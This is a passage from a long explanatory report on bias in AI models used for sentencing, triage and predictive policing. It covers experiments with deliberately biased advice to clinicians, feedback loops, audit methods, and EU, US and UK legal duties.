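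When a defendant's sex affected sentencing, the models generally gave women shorter sentences. When household registration did, they tended to give people registered in rural areas longer sentences than those registered in cities. Earlier studies had found both patterns among human judges. But some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so court records can't be the only source of the bias.

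The judgments also contained the judges' actual sentences, so Hu and colleagues could compare them with the models' sentences in the same cases. They differed by an average of 65 months. Models that came closer to the judges' sentences also tended to have more biases. This may be because models that copy judges more accurately also copy more of their prejudices.

Another explanation is that the more accurate models were less erratic, which would make the same bias easier to detect. The researchers found fewer significant biases at higher temperatures and suggest that randomness may hide them. That randomness would help a defendant little, because the bias would remain on average. The study also could not show how the judges would have responded to the changed details, because each judge had sentenced only the original defendant.

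Most of the models in the study were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer and larger models in the study were not significantly less biased, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek did not have significantly fewer problems. These results are a reason to test current models before trusting them with sentencing, but they are weak evidence of how those models would perform.

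### Asking for the best specialist

A user might tell a model to "answer as the best specialist would", hoping to avoid the influence of weaker practitioners. In theory, this could work, because a model trained on many writers blends their answers, and the instruction could give the experts more weight. In the earlier example of one expert among ten practitioners, doubling the expert's weight would be just enough to make the right answer the most common one for group B.

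But the model can give more weight to the best specialists only if something in the text identifies them. Most medical writing does not report how its author's patients fared, and people selling dubious treatments also call themselves leading specialists. Developers have usually already trained chatbots to sound like competent professionals, so the instruction may change a chatbot's tone more than its advice. The instruction also cannot remove a mistake that specialists share, such as the radiologists' outdated scale for knee damage.

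In Wong's test, the instruction might even fail because the model followed it, since a good specialist would think of intracranial hypertension when a young woman describes those symptoms. Wong suggests that software should judge urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis. A prompt could ask the model to identify the most dangerous plausible cause first and base the urgency on that, which is more precise than asking for the best specialist.

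General instructions to be fair have not worked well. Wang and colleagues added one to the final step of each team's decision, and separately removed every mention of race from the material that step received. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 levels in any combination, because the bias was already in the triage levels and test orders that the copies had passed on. The copies' explanations did not reveal the bias either. In a follow-up run with two of the models, the researchers examined 1,983 explanations from cases where the Black and white versions had received different triage levels, and none mentioned race.

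Removing race from the case before any copy read it worked much better. That left only one version of the patient, so the gap had to be zero. Accuracy was about the same. This is a simple fix when race is medically irrelevant, but other details in a real record may still reveal it.

Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy of the model a different version of the patient, so that the copies combine the versions in their discussion. The gap between the answers of copies given a Black patient and those given a white one shrank by 67 to 94 percent when every copy could read all the others' answers, but it grew in three of the five models when each copy could read only the previous one's answer.

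## How model advice changes later decisions and data

A model that has learned human biases might do little harm if a doctor or judge makes the final decision and catches its mistakes. Researchers have tested this safeguard by knowingly giving professionals wrong advice.

### Clinicians given bad advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians studied descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. They assessed two cases without a model, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood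 of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

Working alone, the clinicians were 73.0 percent accurate. The table shows how advice changed that.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
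| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

At these rates, advice without heatmaps would make clinicians worse on average if it was biased in more than about a fifth of cases. The heatmaps' apparent protection against bias was small enough to be due to chance. Some heatmaps highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, but a clinician would have had to realise that this was a sign of age and unrelated to pneumonia.

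Experience only partly protects doctors against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

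Training physicians to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, and the other half versions with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group scored 14 points lower after adjustment. The advice was optional, but about 70 percent of participants looked at it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

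These experiments used far more bad advice than a good product would give. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in 7 percent of cases. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment. But a low overall error rate doesn't rule out bias. If all 120 errors had involved a group that made up 5 percent of the readings, the model would have been wrong in nearly half of that group's readings.

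### Whether people notice a bias against a group

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested racial and religious bias by showing 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, and trained a language model to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men.

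Without advice, clinicians were no more likely to send the police to Black or Muslim men than to others. When the biased model gave clinicians direct recommendations, their odds of sending the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, which would raise a 30 percent chance to 40 percent. The odds were 1.49 times as high for Muslim men. Clinicians who saw the same model's advice only as flags "for risk of violence" showed no significant bias. The summaries stated the man's race, which may have made participants more careful to avoid bias, so their unaided decisions in real life could be less fair.

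The best evidence in favour of human review comes from sepsis. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult cases. Their model had looked better than the original doctors overall in a test on 6,928 patients' records, but not in complex cases. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

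| | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the model, though their advantage over unaided physicians could be due to chance. They often turned a poor recommendation into a good decision by choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. A few said the advice made them think harder about the patient. But the group as a whole chose the exact treatment the model recommended 18.8 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did, and this increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

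Direct recommendations did the most damage in the hotline study and worked best in the sepsis study. One possible reason is that a physician can adjust a dose, whereas the hotline offered only two choices. A physician can also see that a dose looks wrong for her patient, but a hotline worker would have to compare many calls to notice that a model recommends sending the police to Black men too often.

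Warnings about individual recommendations can help. In a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half the recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained deliberate errors. Physicians scored 7.6 points higher if they saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of each recommendation. This would work less well for a prejudice that all the models share than for planted errors, because the light would probably be green.

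People also reject good advice, as most judges did in the mid-Atlantic bail court. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites a trial of 50 physicians in which a language model alone outperformed the doctors, but giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their diagnoses.

### A recommendation that told judges little

Advice can change a decision even when it contains no new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Court officers described each defendant to a judge by phone, and could mention whether a checklist of up to 24 points rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The checklist stayed the same,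 and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a base of 31 percent. Judges still overrode the recommendation more than half the time. Some of the increase may have come from the predictions themselves, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had already done so in about 80 percent of cases before the law. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff for high risk, before and after the law. For these defendants, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, or roughly 5 or 6 percentage points from a base of 16 percent.

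Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts some of the blame. In a simplified version of the model, a judge demands money bail if:

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance that money bail leads to jail × cost of jailing someone

Suppose money bail leads to jail half the time, jailing someone brings the judge 2 units of criticism, and misconduct by someone released without bail brings 10. Demanding bail then brings an average of 1 unit of criticism for jailing, so the judge demands it from anyone with a risk of misconduct above 10 percent. If the judge can say that the law recommended release, misconduct might bring only 6 units, and the cutoff rises to about 17 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent risk now goes home without bail, although the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

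The results fit this theory but don't prove it. Judges may also have respected the legislature's wishes, or preferred not to give a reason. If the theory is right, a judge who ignores a recommendation to detain someone, even one the judge suspects is biased, would also take more of the blame if that person then committed a crime.

### From advice to records

When a practitioner follows a model's recommendation, the records usually show it as the practitioner's own decision. Suppose doctors order a scan for 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women with the same symptoms. A model trained on these decisions gives the most common answer for each sex, so it recommends a scan for every man and no woman. If a fifth of the doctors follow it and the rest decide as before, the next records will show scans for 68 percent of men and 32 percent of women, widening the gap from 20 points to 36. The model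 will also seem to have improved, because it will match 68 percent of the recorded decisions instead of 60 percent.

A hospital could keep the model's advice from influencing its training data on decisions by asking doctors to decide before they see the advice, and training only on those first answers. The advice would still affect which outcomes are recorded. Kentucky's recommendation led judges to release more people, so the courts could see how more people behaved after release. Recommendations to detain reduce the number of people whose behavior the courts can see.

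### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what happens when software sends police to places with many recorded crimes and then learns from what they find. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but the records contain 60 crimes from A and 40 from B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. Each day, one officer visits one district, choosing A with a probability equal to its share of the records. The officer finds a crime on one visit in ten.

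In 100 days, the officer will visit A about 60 times and B about 40 times, finding about 6 crimes in A and 4 in B. The totals will then be 66 and 44, so A's share will still be 60 percent, and the new records will seem to confirm the old ones.

This process is a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Ensign and colleagues use a known result that A's share eventually settles at a random value from a Beta(60, 40) distribution, which has a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the records had started with 6 crimes in A and 4 in B, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be 15 points, and B would end up with more patrols about a quarter of the time. In both cases, the software never learns that the districts are equal.

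The outcome changes if the officer always visits the district with more records, or if residents report crimes too. In the last column of the table, residents report as many crimes as the officer finds, and half of these reports come from each district.

| District A's share of the records | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the district with more records | Patrols in proportion, plus residents' reports |
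|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 1,000 patrols | 60% | 80% | 56% |
| After 10,000 patrols | 60% | 96% | 52% |

Only in the last column does the loop correct itself. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if officers find crimes equally easily in both districts, A's share tends towards:

A's reporting rate / (A's reporting rate + B's reporting rate)

If residents of A and B report crimes at the same rate, A's share of the records approaches one half, whatever the starting records. If A's residents reported the same crimes twice as often as B's, its share would approach two thirds. This correction also requires patrols to be assigned in proportion to the records. If every patrol went to A, A would get 15 of every 20 new records, and its share would approach 75 percent despite the reports. Reports also do little to correct the records for offences such as drug possession,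 which residents seldom report.

When crime rates differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. Ensign and colleagues prove that if officers find crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, and residents report no crimes, the second district will eventually get all the patrols. This could take a very long time, because if each district started with 50 records, the split would typically reach only 60–40 after about 7,000 recorded crimes. If residents' reports followed the same rates and counted as much as police discoveries, the second district would end up with 53.6 percent of patrols, close to its 52.4 percent share of crime.

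Developers can also prevent the runaway feedback by adjusting the records before the software uses them. In the example, dividing the crimes found by the number of visits would be enough, since 6 crimes in 60 visits and 4 in 40 are the same rate.

Real crime patterns also shift. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems with crime data from Baltimore. Bias between neighbourhoods grew in most scenarios unless a change in recorded crime moved the police elsewhere. Racial bias grew in fewer scenarios. PredPol, a commercial system, was generally the fairest and most accurate on average, but its bias usually grew faster than that of the other systems, so a short trial could make it look fairer than it would be in the long run.

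### Retraining on the people a model accepts

Predictions can also change the people they are about. A patient with a high risk score may get early treatment and never fall ill. Researchers call this performative prediction. A model is "stable" if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model.

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if:

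η = εβ / γ < 1

ε measures how much the population changes when the model changes, β measures how strongly changes in the data affect the slope of the training penalty, and γ measures how sharply the penalty rises as the model moves away from the best one. If η is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model.

That proof assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcome. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider a developer who sees outcomes only for people whose score passes a fixed cutoff. They prove that retraining only on those people's data can produce a model as far from the right one as its settings allow, even if the population never changes.

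The proof uses an example that applies equally well to bail. Suppose every defendant would return to court, and 90 percent have a prior arrest. The model has one setting, θ, between 0 and 5. It estimates the chance of return as 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for people without a prior arrest and 1/(1 + e^θ) for everyone else, and the court releases anyone with an estimated chance of at least 50 percent. Training on everyone's outcomes would set θ to 0, so everyone would get an estimate of 50 percent and be released. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the court releases only people without a prior arrest. They all return, so retraining on their outcomes raises θ to 5. The model now gives the other 90 percent of defendants less than a 1 percent chance of returning, and because they stay detained, the court never sees evidence that this is wrong.

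This model is deliberately crude, since it cannot give everyone a high chance under any setting. The example proves that retraining can fail badly, but not that it usually does.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep the rejected people in the training data, set a lower and upper limit on each one's chance of a good outcome, and train against roughly the worst case within those limits. If the limits are correct and the conditions of the 2020 proof hold, the model's distance from the stable one will eventually be at most:

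κ / (1 − η)

where κ is the largest error that the missing outcomes can add in one round. With κ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the distance is at most 0.2. The model may keep moving within that range, because the researchers do not prove that it settles. The bound on κ shrinks when the model rejects fewer people or the limits are narrower.

Outcomes for similar people can narrow the limits. If 80 percent of released defendants with a nearly identical file return, and such a small difference can change the chance by at most 5 points, the limits are 75 and 85 percent. But the developer has to assume the 5-point maximum, because it can't be estimated from the records of accepted people. In a simulation of lending over 400 rounds, the method came closer to the stable model than the alternatives that also lacked the rejected applicants' outcomes. The main tests used the correct figure for how quickly chances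 change between similar people, but the method still did fairly well when that figure was wrong by up to half.

The guarantee also assumes unlimited data and accurate outcome data for the people the model accepts, so it would not fix bias in whom the police rearrest. Valdrighi and colleagues add that a stable model can be far from the best one.

In one experiment, researchers estimated the missing figure by accepting a few applicants at random. A hospital could do something similar by testing a small random sample of the patients its model rates as low-risk. Courts already get some of the missing outcomes when judges release defendants despite a recommendation to detain them. But judges choose those defendants for a reason, so the behaviour of those released may not show what the detained defendants would have done.

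## Audits and legal duties

Hospitals and courts can try to catch a biased model before it influences many decisions by auditing it, or systematically testing the model or its data for errors and unequal treatment. Most audits compare the model's answers with the recorded ones and check whether it is equally accurate for every group, which works only if the recorded answers are right.

### How a biased model passes

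Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 patients from each of two groups, A and B, and 200 in each group urgently need care. Nurses rate all 200 as urgent in group A but only 120 of the 200 in group B, and they rate nobody else as urgent. An auditor has to choose between two models. The copying model flags 90 percent of the patients whom the nurses rated as urgent. The accurate model flags 90 percent of the patients who urgently need care, regardless of how the nurses rated them. Neither model flags anyone else.

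| | Copying model, group A | Copying model, group B | Accurate model, group A | Accurate model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 180 | 108 | 180 | 180 |
| Share of patients rated urgent whom the model flags | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flagged patients whom nurses rated urgent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Share of truly urgent patients whom the model flags | 90% | 54% | 90% | 90% |

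An auditor who has only the nurses' ratings can calculate the first three rows. In those rows, the copying model appears to treat the groups identically, while the accurate model seems to raise a false alarm for four in ten of the group B patients it flags, so the auditor would wrongly approve the copying model. The first row shows that the copying model flags far fewer people in group B, which hints at the problem, but group B might simply be healthier.

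Ceccon and colleagues warn that testing the model on records the developers set aside doesn't help, because those records have the same label bias.

### Independent measures

The bottom row of the table requires information that does not depend on the nurses' judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues had such information when they compared how ill Black and white patients were at the same cost-based risk score.

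In the emergency department, the auditor could pick 200 unflagged patients at random from each group and ask nurses from another hospital to reassess them without seeing the original ratings. If the department were using the copying model, the nurses would find about 5 urgent patients in group A and 21 in group B. A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance, so 400 reviews would be enough to detect the problem.

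Later events, such as patients' deaths or released defendants' missed hearings, can also serve as the independent measure. But treatment changes outcomes, so a model's correct flag may look like a false alarm if prompt care saves the patient. The measure can also share the labels' bias, for example if the reviewing nurses have the same blind spot as the first ones. An audit that finds no gap is therefore less reassuring when its measure is not fully independent of the labels.

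### Matched cases

Auditors can also submit the same case twice, changing only one detail, such as the patient's race, as researchers have done with language models. They don't need to know the right answer, and a hospital can run the test before buying a product, using invented patients and without access to the training data. Since some models vary their answers at random, auditors should submit identical cases repeatedly to see how much the answers differ by chance.

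This test is good at detecting a model that reacts directly to the changed detail, but it can miss one that infers a patient's group from other information. If the copying model never saw a column for race and had learned the nurses' habits from postcodes, changing the stated race would not affect its output. It would pass with a gap of zero and still miss almost half of group B's urgent patients. The auditor could also vary the postcode, but would have to guess which other details or phrases in the notes reveal the group.

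A gap between groups does not prove unfairness. A young woman and a young man with the same abdominal pain should sometimes get different tests, because the woman could be pregnant. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which differences are justified.

### Dataset documentation

A third kind of audit examines the data rather than the model. The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024, are the most developed guidance of this kind for health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 recommendations, which are in two parts. Under one part, those who compile a dataset should document whom it includes, whom it leaves out and its known limitations. Under the other, developers should identify groups that might be harmed and check how the model performs for them.

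Good documentation of the Boston triage table, for example, would warn developers that the urgency level is one nurse's opinion and that the table doesn't identify the nurse.

Documentation can reveal which people and columns are missing from a dataset and which labels are proxies, but not how biased the labels are. The people who compile a dataset can only report problems they know about. A hospital that has never noticed its doctors undertesting women will not list this as a limitation.

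### Testing for three problems separately

Ceccon and colleagues propose adding numbers to such documents, in what they call a Data Bias Profile. They first measured how much damage three problems do: too few people from a disadvantaged group (under-representation), wrong labels for that group, and features that reveal who belongs to it.

The study used seven public datasets, introducing controlled bias into the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. Removing members of the disadvantaged group created under-representation, and changing some of that group's positive labels to negative created label bias. The table gives the gap between groups, in percentage points, in the share of positive cases that the model correctly identified.

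| Dataset | Original data | Whole group removed | A fifth of its positive labels changed | All its positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| High income in census data, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| No reoffending in COMPAS data, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

On the X-rays, changing a fifth of women's positive labels did more harm than removing every woman from the training data. With that level of label bias, leaving out the disadvantaged group gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although several differences were tiny. Adding more patients from a neglected group could therefore widen the gap if their diagnoses are wrong.

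The COMPAS gap barely changed because the other features in that dataset predict race poorly. A model could identify women's X-rays almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, but the AUC for race in the COMPAS data was only 0.69. The changed labels therefore lowered the predictions for both groups. The researchers also treated the original labels as correct, but the COMPAS labels depend on arrests, so the initial 17-point gap may be misleading.

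The profile measures under-representation as the difference between the two groups' shares of the data. It measures how well features reveal group membership as the AUC of a model trained to predict the group from everything else in the record.

The measure for label bias is less obvious. The auditor trains an ordinary model and checks how often it ranks a positive case above a negative one. Suppose it does so for 90 percent of pairs within group A and 80 percent within group B. It also ranks positives from A above negatives from B 92 percent of the time, but positives from B above negatives from A only 78 percent of the time. The score is the average of the two differences:

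separation difference = [(0.90 − 0.80) + (0.92 − 0.78)] / 2 = 0.12

A high score means the disadvantaged group's labels are harder to predict, as they would be if some were wrong. The auditor doesn't need unbiased data. In the experiments, each measure generally rose when the researchers introduced the problem it was meant to detect and stayed fairly flat when they introduced the others, though the label measure barely changed in the COMPAS data.

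However, the researchers changed labels at random, and real prejudice can be consistent. If nurses underrated every group B patient who arrived without a fever, a model could predict their ratings perfectly and the score would be close to zero. A high score can also have a cause other than bias, such as a disease with less typical symptoms in one group. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that reflect real differences. They also give no threshold for how much bias is too much, so the profile is most useful for showing an auditor where to look.

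### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most detailed attempt to regulate training data directly. Its data rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside approval, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight areas Annex III covers, which include law enforcement, the administration of justice, and access to essential public services.

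*High risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists software that helps prepare judicial decisions as high-risk. A listed system can be exempt from the rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it hardly affects the outcome. But the exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, so it could not apply to a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Police tools can be high-risk too, and the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives the example of software that uses police reports and victims' statements to assess the risk of domestic violence.

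In health care, Annex III also covers emergency triage and eligibility for public services. The European Commission counts software that checks eligibility for a screening programme as high-risk, but not software that only identifies people who need preventive care, unless someone uses its output to set priorities. The American cost-based software ranked patients for extra help, so it would probably count as high-risk if a European public health service used it.

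The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Developers must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps against them. The text specifically mentions cases where a model's outputs influence its future inputs, which is the feedback problem in predictive policing.

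The most useful clause against label bias may be the one that requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who trained a model on medical costs as a proxy for illness would have to say so in writing, and a buyer or regulator could then object.

None of this is binding yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

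| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for uses listed in Annex III, including courts and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

Other systems that are already in use when the rules start will have to comply only if their designs change significantly.

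An auditor can't compare racial groups without knowing people's race, but European privacy law restricts the use of such information. The new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect it, keep it from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Hospitals and courts that use high-risk systems have the same permission, but the article doesn't require them to check for bias.

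In December 2025, the Commission proposed changing device law to exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements by default, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Regulators could reimpose individual requirements later. By early December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee had adopted a position that kept most of the wider proposal, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports, but the change was not yet law.

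### What the United States requires

American federal law focuses more on discrimination than on data. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the health department issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper checklists to machine-learning models. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

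The kidney formula that adjusted for race is an obvious target of the duty to search for risky inputs. The cost-based software didn't use race, so race would not have brought it under that duty. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied, but a hospital would first have had to notice the problem.

Enforcement has narrowed. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. Most biased models in this field would fall into that category. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended protection to gender identity.

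From January 2025, a separate federal transparency rule required companies that sell certified health-record software to show users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply with it. These include how the developer chose the training data, whether the tool uses race or similar features, and how the developer tested it for fairness. In December 2025, the office in charge of certification proposed abolishing this requirement, often called the "model card" rule, as part of a wider cut in regulation.

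The two rules depend on each other. When the health department judges whether a hospital has made reasonable efforts, it can consider whether the developer had told the hospital about a risk of discrimination. Without model cards, hospitals would have to negotiate for this information, and those that never asked might more easily claim they didn't know about the risk.

### Rules for courts

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had received six years in prison after the judge saw a report containing his COMPAS scores. He argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. The court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that include COMPAS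 scores to warn judges about the tool's limits, including that some studies had questioned whether it rated too many minority offenders as high-risk.

A judge can do little with a warning of this kind, because it doesn't indicate how large the bias might be or whether it affected the defendant. Albright's Kentucky study suggests that a recommendation can sway judges even when it gives them almost no new information.

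Some American states have gone further for bail. New York's 2019 reform requires any tool used to inform release decisions to produce results free from discrimination by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Researchers must validate the tool regularly, and anyone can request the studies and the underlying data, with names removed. Idaho passed a law the same year that opens the data used to build a pretrial tool to public inspection and bars companies from claiming trade secrecy to avoid disclosure. A similar rule for sentencing would have given Loomis a stronger case, but Idaho's law covers only bail.

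Judges in England and Wales work under official guidance on AI, not a statute. The guidance makes them personally responsible for decisions issued in their name and warns that AI tools reflect the errors and biases in their training data. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) reports that judges there have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025. In September 2025, a tax tribunal judge became the first to confirm using it in a reported decision, to summarise the parties' documents. Scotland's court service has said that it does not use AI for judicial decisions and is not considering doing so.

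### How much anyone has checked

Sargeant's review, which the Nuffield Foundation commissioned, identifies 45 tools being used, trialled or explored in administrative, civil and family justice in the UK. It shows that courts and public bodies seldom publish evidence about their tools.

| Publicly available evaluation | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| In progress | 1 |
| Published | 7 |

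Of the 27 tools already in live use, 22 had no published evaluation. The government conducted three of the seven published evaluations, all of tools it had built, a vendor commissioned one, and academics conducted the other three. Some organisations may also have run unpublished internal tests.

Most of the tools handle tasks such as transcription, scheduling and legal research, and Sargeant found none that make final legal decisions. But no study in the review examined what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK. The evaluations mainly measured whether staff saved time or liked the results. Human review is supposed to catch mistakes, but developers said it was part of the design for only 17 tools, and no evaluation tested whether it worked.

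The review excludes most of criminal justice, where the stakes are higher. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), an older survey of British police and criminal-court software, found that basic facts about who used which tool were hard to obtain.

### Regulating the data or the results

The main argument for legal duties on data is that tests of results can fail in the way the first table shows. Duties on data also apply before anyone gets hurt. Developers are often the only people who can find out how the labels were produced, since a hospital that buys a finished product sees only its predictions.

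One argument against requiring accurate, representative data is that such data can still produce a biased model. The bills behind the cost-based software were presumably correct, and its training data could have included every Black patient in the country without closing the gap. Representativeness is also the easiest requirement to satisfy, because a developer only has to count people. In the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, representation usually mattered much less than the labels. A company could therefore spend its compliance budget on balancing its dataset and leave biased labels uncorrected.

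Legal duties about training data are even harder to meet for language models, because nobody can check every medical opinion in a collection that includes much of the internet. A hospital can, however, test the finished model's output for its own patients. A duty that covers the model's results also lets developers choose how to fix a problem.

European groups disagree about whether AI in medical devices needs a separate procedure on top of device law. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that device law already makes companies prove that their products work in patients, so a separate procedure for AI would duplicate that effort without making anyone safer. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) replies that moving devices out of the AI Act's main regime would leave them "high-risk" in name only. The industry has a point about duplication, but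 a clinical study can show that a device works well on average without showing that it works equally well for each group. If the study uses doctors' diagnoses as the standard, it will also repeat their mistakes.

Where a model can be checked against an outcome that the recorded practitioners did not decide, such as a heart attack or a missed court date, regulators could require developers to report the results by group. This would probably catch more bias than any rule about how to assemble a dataset. Ceccon and colleagues make the related recommendation that developers look for several possible labels and compare them. Sentencing has no such outcome. Sargeant notes that legal data rarely contain a "ground truth" and that it can be hard to tell a systematic bias from valid legal reasoning. A regulator could still require tests on matched cases, to check that a model would give the same sentence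 to two defendants who differ only by group. But that test can't show whether the sentence is too harsh for both of them, so defendants would also need to know whose past decisions the model had learned from.
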